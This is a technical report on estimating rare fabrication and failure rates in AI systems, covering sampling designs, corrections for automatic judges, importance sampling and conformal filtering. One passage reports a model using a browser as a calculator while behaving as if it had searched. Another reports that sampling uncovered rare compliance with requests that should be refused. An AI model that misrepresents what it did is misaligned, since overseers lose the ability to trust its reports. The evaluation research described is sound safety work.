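If a hospital's reviewers read all the notes that the detector flags, and only those, they would learn how many flags are justified but not how many errors the detector missed. Suppose the detector flags 50,000 notes and passes another million, and reviewers confirm errors in 10,000 of the flagged notes. They would get the same result whether 100 or 10,000 of the unflagged notes contained errors.

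To estimate how many bad notes the detector missed, reviewers have to read a random sample of the unflagged notes. If they read 3,000 and find no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate, which allows about 1,000 bad notes per million. The detector would then have caught at least 10,000 of 11,000 bad notes, or 91%. Showing that it caught 97% would take an error-free sample of about 9,700 notes.

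The sample has to grow as errors become rarer. If reviewers had confirmed only 1,000 bad notes among those flagged, a 97% catch rate would mean at most 31 misses in the million. To rule out more than 31, reviewers would need a sample of about 97,000 clean notes.

With both samples, the hospital can estimate the overall failure rate:

failure rate = flagged share × error rate among flagged notes + unflagged share × error rate among unflagged notes

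If the product corrects flagged notes automatically, reviewers should read the corrected versions, since those are what enter the record.

Oberst and colleagues describe how Abridge monitors notes in use through clinicians' edits, comments and star ratings. Like complaints, these reveal only errors that a clinician noticed. Oberst and colleagues also call audits essential, but do not say how Abridge chooses which notes to audit or whether it samples unflagged notes at random.

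Fox and colleagues mixed 13 proposals that their own procedure had rejected with confirmed errors and showed them to two clinicians, who did not know which were which. The clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors. These 13 came from a group of 1,697 that the models had rated important, so the procedure may well have discarded more real errors than the 618 it confirmed.

However, the two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree that a suspected error was an error. Adding sentences known to be sound would have tested this. The check also could not reveal errors that no model had proposed.

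### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Reading notes is slow, so a vendor may prefer to have an automatic judge grade a large sample and then correct for the judge's known error rates. The flagged outputs are a mixture of real fabrications and false alarms:

flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged share = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

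Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity flags 4% of outputs. The estimate then depends almost entirely on its specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 98% | 2.3% |
| 97% | 1.1% |
| 96% | 0% |
| 95% | −1.2% |

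At a specificity of 96%, false alarms alone would account for every flag. A negative estimate means that at least one input is wrong, perhaps only by chance. Sensitivity affects the estimate much less. With a specificity of 97%, lowering sensitivity from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only from 1.1% to 1.3%.

Both error rates are specific to one judge, so a vendor that changes its judge has to measure them again. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small models label the same answers to medical questions, for example by whether the answer advised the patient to seek care. Agreement was barely better than chance, with an average kappa of 0.118. Vaguely worded questions drew such advice more often than detailed ones according to one judge's labels and less often according to another's, and both differences were statistically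 significant.

### The uncertainty in the corrected rate

A tester estimates the judge's error rates from a calibration set, a collection of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. Three papers explain how to allow for the uncertainty this estimation adds: *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

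Their notation is easy to mix up. Lee and colleagues treat a correct output as the positive result, so what they call sensitivity is the share of sound outputs that the judge passes. Feng and colleagues treat a failure as positive. Chen and colleagues leave the choice open, and the table assumes that their positive result is a fabrication:

| | Lee and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
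|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fabrications flagged (sensitivity) | q₀ | q₁ | TPR |
| Share of sound outputs passed (specificity) | q₁ | q₀ | 1 − FPR |
| True failure rate | 1 − θ | θ | R_M |

Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval around the Rogan–Gladen estimate. In terms of fabrications, its variance is approximately:

[F(1 − F)/n + R² × S(1 − S)/a + (1 − R)² × C(1 − C)/b] / (S + C − 1)²

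*F* is the share of the *n* judged outputs that the checker flagged, and *R* is the corrected failure rate. *S* is the sensitivity, measured on *a* known fabrications, and *C* is the specificity, measured on *b* known sound outputs. Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly, for example by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group in the calibration set.

Suppose the judge grades 100,000 outputs and flags 4%. In the calibration set, it catches 90 of 100 fabrications and wrongly flags 30 of 1,000 sound outputs. After correcting for these error rates, the estimated fabrication rate is about 1.1%, with a 95% interval from 0 to about 2.3%. About 98% of the variance comes from uncertainty about how often the judge wrongly flags sound outputs, so grading another million outputs would hardly narrow the interval.

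Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide the human labels between sound and fabricated outputs. With these figures, about 1,020 of 1,100 labels should go to sound outputs. A vendor that fills its calibration set with fabrications will have too few sound outputs to estimate precisely how often the checker wrongly flags them, which is the more important error rate.

But at a failure rate of 1.1%, people would have to read about 8,700 outputs to find the 100 fabrications. They could then estimate the failure rate directly from those outputs, without the judge, with an interval from about 0.9% to 1.4%.

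Lee and colleagues compare their method with human labels alone, assuming the same number of labels and unlimited grading by the judge. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, their condition implies that both must exceed about 99% for the judge to help measure a failure rate of 1%, and about 99.9% for a rate of 0.1%. The judge has to be wrong less often than the system it is grading. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

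### Prediction-powered inference

Chen and colleagues compare this correction with prediction-powered inference, which does not need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. People check a random sample of outputs, and the tester subtracts the judge's average error in that sample from its flagged share in the large set:

estimated rate = judge's rate in large set − (judge's rate in sample − human rate in sample)

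Suppose the judge flags 4.0% of 100,000 outputs. In a sample of 1,100, it flags 47 and people find 13 fabrications. The judge's count is too high by 34, or 3.1% of the sample. Subtracting 3.1 percentage points from 4.0% gives an estimated fabrication rate of 0.9%.

A tuned version starts from the human rate and adds only part of the judge's information, using more of it when the judge's verdicts closely follow the human ones. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, the tuned version is at least as precise as the plain one, and the plain one is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect.

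Their formulas give these margins of error for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, when the true failure rate is 1.1% and people have checked 1,100 random outputs:

| Method | 95% margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±1.18 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | ±1.03 |
| Human labels alone | ±0.63 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±0.56 |

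The first two methods do worse than leaving the judge out. The tuned version does slightly better, with the judge's 100,000 verdicts helping about as much as 300 more human labels would.

The method becomes unreliable when fabrications are rarer still. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,100 has about a one-in-three chance of containing no fabrications. When that happens, the tuned version finds no connection between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, gives the judge no weight, and estimates a rate of zero with no apparent uncertainty. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be almost 0.3%. Chen and colleagues ran their simulations with true rates between 10% and 90%, so they did not test this case.

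Adding known fabrications to the sample does not solve the problem, because prediction-powered inference assumes that the sample and the large set contain the same share of fabrications. Lee and colleagues show that it gives biased results when the shares differ, while the Rogan–Gladen correction does not. But that correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets. If the judge catches 97% of altered statements but 80% of the drafting model's own errors, calibrating on altered statements will make the product look better than it is.

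### Testing a promised limit

A buyer may only want to know whether the failure rate is below a promised limit. Feng and colleagues designed a test for this. A product passes only if the judge flags so few outputs that a failure rate at or above the limit is implausible.

For a limit L, a product exactly at the limit would have this share of its outputs flagged:

expected flagged share = (1 − specificity) + L × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

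The test then subtracts a margin of 1.645 standard errors to allow for chance variation in both the judged outputs and the calibration set. This is meant to limit the risk of certifying a bad product to about 5%.

With the judge and calibration set from the example above and a limit of 2%, the expected flagged share is 4.7% and the threshold is about 3.9%. The judge flagged 4.0%, so the product narrowly fails, although its estimated failure rate is only 1.1%. With a limit of 1%, the threshold falls to 2.98%. Even a product that never fabricated would then fail more often than it passed, because the judge would flag about 3% of its outputs. The test is still valid because it seldom certifies a bad product, but with this judge it can't reliably certify a good one.

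The opposite failure is more dangerous. Suppose the calibration set contains only five fabrications and the judge catches all of them. The formula then treats its sensitivity as exactly 100%, with no uncertainty. A judge with a true sensitivity of 60% would catch all five about 8% of the time. With no false alarms, it would flag 0.9% of outputs from a product that fails 1.5% of the time. For a limit of 1% and 100,000 judged outputs, the threshold is 0.95%, so the test would certify the product.

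Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may lose precision when calibration sets are very small or failures are rare, and suggest using exact binomial bounds in those cases. If the checker caught all five of five fabrications, the exact lower bound on its sensitivity would be about 55%, and a tester who used that figure would not certify the product.

### When one model both edits and grades

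A company that already runs a detector on every draft can easily run it again on the finished notes. Suppose the vendor of Product A corrects each note until its detector flags nothing. Running the detector again will then find no unsupported statements, but the notes will still contain the 30 errors per 100,000 sentences that it missed in the drafts. Although the detector catches 97% of the errors in drafts, it catches almost none of those in finished notes, because the corrector has already removed the errors that the detector can find.

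Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old sensitivity of 97% would not help, because the judge's sensitivity has changed. Abridge has not published a rate for finished notes, so there is no sign that it has made this mistake.

A model used for a second check tends to miss the same things it missed in the first, but using the same model twice does not always make the result too lenient. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, the model that proposed the errors later rejected more than 90% of its own proposals when told to be strict.

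A judge from a different developer may catch some of the remaining errors, but they are likely to be harder than average for it to detect too. Suppose a second judge catches 90% of errors in drafts but only 40% of those that got past the first detector. It would flag 12 of the 30 remaining errors, and a vendor that corrected for 90% sensitivity would estimate that only about 13 had remained. To avoid this underestimate, people have to label a sample of finished notes, and the tester has to measure the second judge's sensitivity on the errors they find.

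## Estimating failures too rare for ordinary sampling

Even with a perfect judge, the rate of rare fabrications would be hard to measure, because the tester would still have to find enough of them. About 300,000 summaries without a fabrication would show that a system errs less than once in 100,000, but not whether its true rate is 1 in 200,000 or 1 in 10 million. Researchers have developed several ways to measure such rates with fewer runs. Most of these methods concentrate testing where failures are likely, then adjust the estimate to correct for that.

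### Why the sample must be so large

When failures are rare and independent, the number in a sample typically varies by about the square root of the expected number. A tester who expects 100 failures will find between 90 and 110 about two-thirds of the time, which puts the estimated rate within about 10% of the true rate. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the tester needs 10 million runs to expect 100 failures.

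Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, get the same number from the standard formula for the sample size n, where p is the failure rate and ε is the standard error the tester will accept:

n ≈ p / ε²

Engineers call 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000, "five nines." Estimating a failure rate that low (p = 1/100,000) with a standard error of one in a million (ε = 1/1,000,000) takes a sample of n = 10 million. Even then, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2 failures per 100,000.

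### Sampling the risky cases more heavily

Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, or strata, and samples each one separately. The tester then combines the results, weighting each group by its share of the traffic.

Suppose that 99% of a system's outputs are routine and fail once in 100,000, while the other 1% are difficult and fail once in 100. The overall failure rate is:

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

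That is about 11 in 100,000, and the difficult outputs account for 91% of the failures. But a random sample of 100,000 outputs would include only about 1,000 difficult ones.

*TS-Neyman* (2026) gives the classical rule for sampling more efficiently, Neyman allocation, which samples each group in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. For a pass-or-fail outcome, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's failure rate.

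| Group | Share of traffic | Standard deviation | Share × standard deviation | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99% | 0.0032 | 0.0031 | 76% |
| Difficult | 1% | 0.0995 | 0.0010 | 24% |

Suppose the tester takes 76,000 routine outputs and finds 1 failure, and takes 24,000 difficult ones and finds 240. The estimated failure rate is:

0.99 × 1/76,000 + 0.01 × 240/24,000 ≈ 0.000113

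Dividing 241 failures by 100,000 outputs would give a rate more than 20 times too high, because the sample contains 24 times as many difficult outputs as ordinary sampling would produce.

The variance of the stratified estimate is about 6.5 times smaller than that of a random sample of the same size, so a random sample would need about 650,000 outputs to match it. Nearly all of this gain comes from the uneven allocation. Sampling both groups in proportion to their traffic would reduce the variance by only about 1%.

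One routine failure raises the estimate as much as 31 difficult ones do. If the tester finds no failures among the 76,000 routine outputs, that group's failure rate could still be as high as 4 in 100,000. A tester who wants a firm upper bound as well as a good estimate should therefore sample more routine outputs than the rule recommends.

The rule also depends on the failure rates that the tester is trying to measure. *TS-Neyman* proposes adjusting the allocation as results come in. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, instead ask a smaller model each question ten times and group the questions by how much its answers differ. Across several benchmarks, this method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than random sampling. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports needing up to 12.9% fewer human reviews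 when an automatic judge predicts human ratings well in one group and poorly in the other.

These savings are small because errors on ordinary benchmarks are common and widely spread. If two equally large groups fail 10% and 40% of the time, even the best allocation reduces the required sample by only about 17%. Stratification helps most when a small, identifiable part of the traffic produces most of the failures.

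### Failures that cluster on a few numbers

Kim and colleagues looked for such concentrations without knowing in advance where they would be. They turned nine school maths problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Each template has roughly 100,000 versions, and a formula gives the right answer to every version, so grading takes almost no effort.

The researchers tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered each question several times, and the researchers counted a failure if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied. To repeat experiments without generating new answers each time, they stored 16 to 40 answers to each question and drew from those.

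The failures were far from random:

- In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the ratio contained one cup of water. The model often brought in a conversion between cups and teaspoons that the problem did not call for.
- In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In one answer it calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.
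- In a problem about harvesting fruit, 81% of Gemini's failures involved a field of 35 units, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

Names and places made little difference. More votes made the clustering stronger, because voting removes occasional mistakes but not those a model makes nearly every time.

### The cross-entropy method, step by step

To exploit this clustering, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, an established technique for estimating the probability of rare events. It begins with the ordinary distribution, P, in which every version of a problem is equally likely. It then builds a second distribution, Q, that favours the versions on which the model fails:

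1. Draw a batch of questions from Q, which at first is the same as P.
2. Run the model and keep the questions it fails.
3. Give each failure a weight of P/Q, the question's probability under ordinary sampling divided by its probability under the current sampling.
4. For each value of each variable, such as the fraction 2/7, calculate its share of the weighted failures.
5. Move Q a tenth of the way towards those shares, and repeat for ten rounds.
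6. Mix some ordinary sampling back in (10%, 30% or 50% in the study), so that no question becomes almost impossible to draw.

In the juggling problem, the fraction of blue balls can take 31 values, so 2/7 normally appears in 3.2% of questions. If questions with 2/7 account for 82% of the weighted failures in every round, their share of the questions rises to 0.9 × 3.2% + 0.1 × 82%, or about 11%, after the first round and to about 55% after ten. Mixing in 10% ordinary sampling lowers that last figure to 49%.

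The tester then draws a final sample of n questions and corrects for the uneven sampling, a technique called importance sampling:

estimated failure rate = (sum of P/Q over all failures) / n

For simplicity, suppose only the share of 2/7 has changed. A failure with 2/7 then has a weight of 3.2/49, or about 0.065, and a failure with any other fraction has a weight of about 1.9. If 100,000 questions produce 650 failures with 2/7 and 5 with other fractions, the weighted total is 650 × 0.065 + 5 × 1.9, or about 52, so the estimated rate is about 52 in 100,000.

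These weights make the estimate correct on average, provided that Q can produce every question the model might fail. The estimate's precision depends on where the failures lie. In this example, the variance is about 2.5 times smaller than with ordinary sampling, and most of the remaining variance comes from the few failures without 2/7. The study's actual efficiency gains for this model and problem were similar, between 2.4 and 5.4 times.

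### Where the saving of 156 times came from

The cross-entropy method reduced the number of runs most for Gemini on the harvest problem with 16 votes, where ordinary sampling would need 156 times as many runs for an equally narrow interval. The study's measure of concentration implies that at least 97% of the failures in this case involved 35 × 43.

The largest saving on any other problem was 17 times. Most savings were more than two times, but there was no saving in some cases. With four votes instead of 16, the saving for Gemini on the harvest problem was at most 1.3 times.

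The reported savings are also somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues tried many combinations of batch size and sample size and reported the most efficient ones, leaving out those whose intervals missed the true rate too often. They could identify these because they had stored answers to every question, but a tester who does not know the true rate cannot.

Still, the measurements showed differences that an ordinary benchmark would miss. On a problem about fish, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate with 16 votes, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss. Despite the study's title, the lowest failure rate it measured was 1.7 in 10,000, 17 times the five-nines failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

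In nine of the 27 combinations of model and problem, Kim and colleagues found no failures in about 100,000 questions, so they left these combinations out of the savings results. The method cannot help in such cases, because Q does not change when a batch contains no failures. The tester must then rely on ordinary sampling and the bound for a clean sample. They report an upper bound of about 5 in a million for these combinations, based on a million draws. But those draws reused the stored answers to about 100,000 questions, so the evidence probably supports only a looser bound.

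Finding one cluster and missing another may be worse. Suppose a tester draws 100,000 cases, a tenth of them from ordinary traffic, and the learned distribution steers the rest away from a second kind of failure that affects 1 in 20,000 ordinary outputs. The sample will miss that kind of failure about 60% of the time. When it does, the estimate will be too low, and the confidence interval won't account for the error because it reflects only the failures the tester found.

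Weights can also make an estimate unstable. If a tester samples an apparently safe case at a hundredth of its normal frequency and it fails, that one failure counts as a hundred. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that a method with a separate weight for each question was no better than random sampling on their benchmarks. They attributed this to questions that were easy for the smaller model but not for the tested model, so they sampled by group instead.

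### Rare answers to a single question

The maths study looked for rare inputs, questions that a model tends to get wrong. A failure can also be a rare output. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a system could summarise the same patient record correctly 9,999 times and invent a diagnosis the next time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) separates randomness in the inputs from randomness in the outputs, and credits Wu and Hilton with formalising the estimation problem in 2025.

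Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that testing one answer per request can miss many failures. They gave several models 313 requests that a safe model should refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, without randomness, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with randomness, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

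To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they adjusted the model's internal values to make bad answers more common. They sampled from the altered model and gave each bad answer this weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, so small differences compound. If the altered model is 1% more likely than the original to choose each of 300 words, it is about 20 times more likely to write the whole answer. Weights can therefore vary greatly between long answers. The researchers limited this partly by letting the altered model write only the opening and having the original model finish.

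Their method matched the estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also tested hallucination with 20 leading questions. The benefit was smaller there than for rarer behaviour because the models hallucinated often enough for direct sampling to work fairly well. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor could not use it on most commercial products.

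Path sampling, which physicists developed to study rare events, finds unusual answers by repeated editing. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) start with a complete answer, cut it at some point and let the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favouring answers with more of the trait under study. After many thousands of edits at several strengths of bias, the researchers combine the results and correct for the bias to recover the probabilities under ordinary sampling.

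Path sampling was tested on a very small model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often its text would be hard to read. For the same amount of generated text, path sampling could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. But its estimates for the most extreme texts were rough, and longer runs might have changed some of them by nearly 100%.

Path sampling works best when the trait increases gradually, as reading difficulty does. A fabricated dose is harder to approach step by step, because a note that correctly gives 20 milligrams is no closer to containing the error than any other accurate note. For such cases, Dorman and colleagues suggest building a smoother substitute score.

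A third approach, weighted ensembles, keeps the original model but changes which partly written answers it continues. Suppose the model starts 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and pauses after a few words. Ten of them look likely to go wrong. The software copies these ten at random until there are 500, which share the ten answers' total weight of 1%. It cuts the other 990 down to 500, which share the remaining 99%. The model then continues all 1,000 answers, and the software repeats the process several times. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the finished answers that failed.

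Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) prove in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that this estimate is correct on average no matter how the software groups the answers, but good grouping is essential for precision. In their main test, on toxic stories from another small model, the best grouping was 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. Random grouping was about a fifth as efficient as direct sampling, and 91% of its runs gave an estimate of zero.

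Even the best version was unreliable in a single run, with estimates that averaged 1.3 in 100,000 and had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000. The rate treated as true was also uncertain, because it came from only about 13 toxic stories among a million. In the same test, the method of Angell and colleagues gave estimates with a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000. Direct sampling with the same budget would have had a standard deviation of about 2.9 in 100,000, so the earlier saving of 10 to 20 times did not carry over to this task.

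Weighted ensembles can also give more accurate estimates than competing methods when the definition of a failure changes after sampling, which could matter to a vendor that revises what it counts as a "severe" error. When Liu, Didier and colleagues broadened the definition of a toxic story and rescored the same samples, the weighted ensembles' estimates of the new rate were off by 1–14%, while the two competing methods underestimated it by about 60%.

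In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) compare a model's word probabilities before and after the training that made a failure rare. They then push the model in the opposite direction until it fails often enough to measure. They use those failures to calculate how quickly the failure rate falls as the model returns to its trained state, and extrapolate to estimate the trained model's rate.

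The published tests used up to about 1,000 labelled answers to estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling. That is accurate enough to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, but not to settle whether a vendor had narrowly kept its promise. A vendor that had trained a model to stay within its documents would have the versions from before and after that training and could try this method, but the published tests concern faults in computer code.

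### Searching for failures does not give a rate

Many testers look for failures by hand, or with software that writes difficult prompts. Suppose such a team asks the lease assistant 500 tricky questions and gets 12 fabrications. The team can't calculate a failure rate for tenants from this result, because nobody knows how often tenants ask such questions.

A tester can concentrate on outputs that are likely to contain failures and still estimate the overall failure rate, if the tester knows each output's probability of being selected. Suppose a hospital has a million summaries, and software marks 10,000 as suspicious. Reviewers read a random tenth of the suspicious summaries and a random thousandth of the rest. Each error they find in the first group represents 10 errors, and each one in the second represents 1,000. If they find 40 errors in the first group and 1 in the second, the estimate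 is 40 × 10 + 1 × 1,000, or 1,400 errors per million. The reviewers read only about 2,000 summaries, but the estimate is rough because most of it comes from a single error.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of test directly. In the first, a new model wrote the next reply in random ChatGPT conversations. The second used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which come from real conversations that had previously caused misbehaviour. For types of disallowed content whose frequency later changed by at least half, the random conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts.

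In one case, the share of unsafe replies about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% between two models on the challenging prompts, but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 in actual use. Estimates from the challenging prompts would therefore have been wrong about the direction of change, and too high by a factor of about 50 for the first model and 200 for the second.

Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a random sample of 1 million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, but leave this to future work. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use a browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35 per 100,000, apparently because the simulation did not reproduce real conditions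 closely enough. Forecasts for a grounded system could be similarly inaccurate if the simulated search step behaved differently from the product's.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) try to track how rare bad behaviour is while searching for it. Their software draws prompts from an artificial distribution, keeps those that produce the worst behaviour, generates similar ones and repeats. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, prompts that survive four stages represent the worst 1 in 10,000. The method needs no access to a model's internals and can use as few as 200 evaluations. But the probability applies only to that artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading it as a rate in actual use.

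Some researchers keep these aims separate. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ranks prompts by priority for retesting, without first estimating how often each one fails. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes its 900 labelled answers as a set for comparing automatic labels, not an estimate of how common hallucination is. Hallucination rates in that set ranged from 30% to 72%, depending on the question collection.

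### Could these methods test a grounded system?

School maths problems suit the cross-entropy method unusually well. Each version is defined by a short list of numbers and names, so the method can detect that 2/7, for example, makes the model fail more often. A patient's record has no such list. A tester could describe it by features such as its length, the number of drugs or the hospital's template, but the model's failures may depend on something else, such as two notes that contradict each other.

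Grading also takes much more work. Even with the smallest batches Kim and colleagues used, ten rounds would require labels for 5,000 outputs, or more than 400 hours of review at five minutes each. An automatic judge would reduce that work, but the method would then learn to find outputs that the judge flags, including false alarms, and would miss fabrications that the judge fails to flag.

Voting also makes the maths results harder to apply, because most grounded products presumably generate one answer rather than taking a majority vote over 16. With four votes, the savings ranged from none to about sixfold, and Kim and colleagues expect their method to work less well without voting, when errors are more scattered.

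Methods for rare outputs estimate the risk for one prompt at a time, but a hospital has a different record for every patient. Angell and colleagues found that just rewording a request could change the probability of a bad answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one patient's record may therefore be a poor guide to the risk for another's.

Nobody appears to have published a rare-event estimate of fabrication in a grounded system. The closest study is *The RAT* (2026), which examines how to allocate a limited number of human labels when evaluating retrieval-augmented generation. It starts with 100 labelled cases, then compares using further labels to check whether the search succeeded or whether the answer did. Labels on the search step gave better estimates of how well a system followed its policy on when to answer. They were especially useful for a Qwen model, which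 abstained after 46% of failed searches but only 4% of successful ones.

Williams and colleagues measured a category called "Fabricated Facts" in ChatGPT. An automatic grader found it in about 268 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.2, or roughly 1 in 370. But the study excluded conversations with attached files, so the figure is weak evidence about answers drawn from uploaded documents.

Stratified sampling is the easiest of these methods to transfer, because it needs only a rough way to sort outputs by risk. A vendor could use its own detector to mark the most suspicious 1% of outputs, then have people review random samples from both groups. The saving depends on how many of the fabrications fall in the suspicious group:

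| Share of fabrications in the suspicious 1% | Reduction in sample size | Reviews needed to measure 1 in 100,000 to within a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no better than chance) | None | 10 million |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 6 million |
| 90% | 6 times | 1.7 million |
| 99% | 25 times | 400,000 |

These figures assume the tester chooses the best allocation, which requires a rough idea of the shares in advance. If the detector puts fewer fabrications in the suspicious group than expected, the estimate will be less precise than planned but still correct on average, because reviewers also sample the other 99%. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends sampling in groups for a similar reason, to protect against scores that do not match the real risk.

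Even with a very good detector, therefore, most vendors can't measure a rate of 1 in 100,000. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is more realistic. If the suspicious 1% contained 90% of the fabrications, measuring that rate to within a tenth of its value would take about 16,000 reviews instead of 100,000. At five minutes each, those 16,000 reviews would take roughly 1,400 hours.

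## Guarantees by design: exact quotation and calibrated filtering

A vendor that cannot review enough outputs to measure a very low failure rate can try to build a product that makes some fabrications impossible. This works well for quotations. Vendors can also filter out doubtful statements or run the model several times, but those methods only limit how often errors occur, and the limit depends on data and assumptions.

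### Quotations that the model cannot invent

A language model that generates a quotation can change a word or make up the whole passage. To prevent this, a system can have the model output only a location, such as "document 1, sentence 2", and use ordinary software to copy the text from there. The developer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with describing this kind of pattern, which Yeung called "Deterministic Quoting".

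*Citations*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, describes a feature in which software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. Claude marks its citations in a standard format, and software converts each mark into the cited text and its location. In the page's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When Claude answers that the sky is blue, the citation points to characters 20 to 36 and reproduces the second sentence. In May 2026, Anthropic described these citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. The current page omits that phrase but describes the same process.

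Another option is string matching. The model writes the quotation, and software searches the documents for the same characters and removes any quotation it cannot find. The match has to be exact, apart from harmless differences such as line breaks. A rule that accepted 85% similarity would pass "The tenant may keep pets" as a quotation from a lease containing "The tenant may not keep pets", because only four of the original 28 characters are missing.

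With either method, an invented quotation cannot reach the reader, whatever the question or document. Nobody needs to sample answers to establish this. A tester should instead read the code and look for ways around it:

- The model may put its own words in quotation marks in the main text of the answer. The product has to match those against the documents too, or remove the marks.
- Software extracts the text of a PDF before the model sees it. If the extraction turns £900 into £90, the quotation will faithfully repeat the mistake.
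- The model may cite nothing. Anthropic warns that a prompt asking for nothing but JSON, a data format, may produce few or no citations.

### What a genuine quotation leaves open

Exact quotation does not ensure that the rest of the answer is right. The lease provides an example of each remaining problem:

- **Quotation out of context:** The system quotes "the landlord returns it" about the deposit, but leaves out the rest of the sentence, which allows deductions for repairs. Copying whole sentences prevents this particular cut, but an exception in the next sentence could still go missing.
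- **Wrong paraphrase:** The system tells the tenant to give two weeks' notice, and beside this it correctly quotes the clause that requires two months.
- **Outdated source:** The system quotes the rent as £900, but the landlord and tenant have since agreed on £950 in a letter that nobody uploaded.
- **Omission:** The tenant asks what the lease forbids or requires, and the system quotes the clauses on rent and notice but not the ban on pets.

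Only the wrong paraphrase is itself a fabrication, though the cropped quotation may lead to one. LexisNexis's promise about linked citations has the same gaps.

A vendor could go further and display only quotations. That would rule out wrong paraphrases, but it would make the product more like a search engine, and the reader would have to combine the passages. If the model writes its own sentences, someone still has to measure how often they misstate the source.

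### How conformal filtering works

Conformal filtering deals with those sentences by deleting the doubtful ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

1. The system answers a set of calibration questions, and software splits each answer into statements.
2. A scoring method rates each statement. For example, it may count how often the statement recurs when the model answers the same question again.
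3. People label each statement as supported or unsupported.
4. For each answer, software finds the highest score of any unsupported statement. Deleting everything up to that score would leave only supported statements.
5. Software sorts these scores from lowest to highest and picks one of them as the threshold for all future answers.

Suppose the four statements about the lease score 0.9 for the notice period, 0.7 for the deposit scheme, 0.6 for the 14-day deadline and 0.3 for the carpets. Only the notice period has support, so this answer needs a threshold of 0.7.

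With n calibration answers and an acceptable error level α, the threshold is the score in position k, where the brackets mean rounding up:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

For 19 answers and an error level of 10%, k is 18. The reason this works is simple. If a new answer comes from the same pool as the 19, the threshold it needs is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 18 of those 20 places, the chosen threshold is high enough to remove every unsupported statement. The guarantee is therefore:

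P(every remaining statement is supported) ≥ 1 − α

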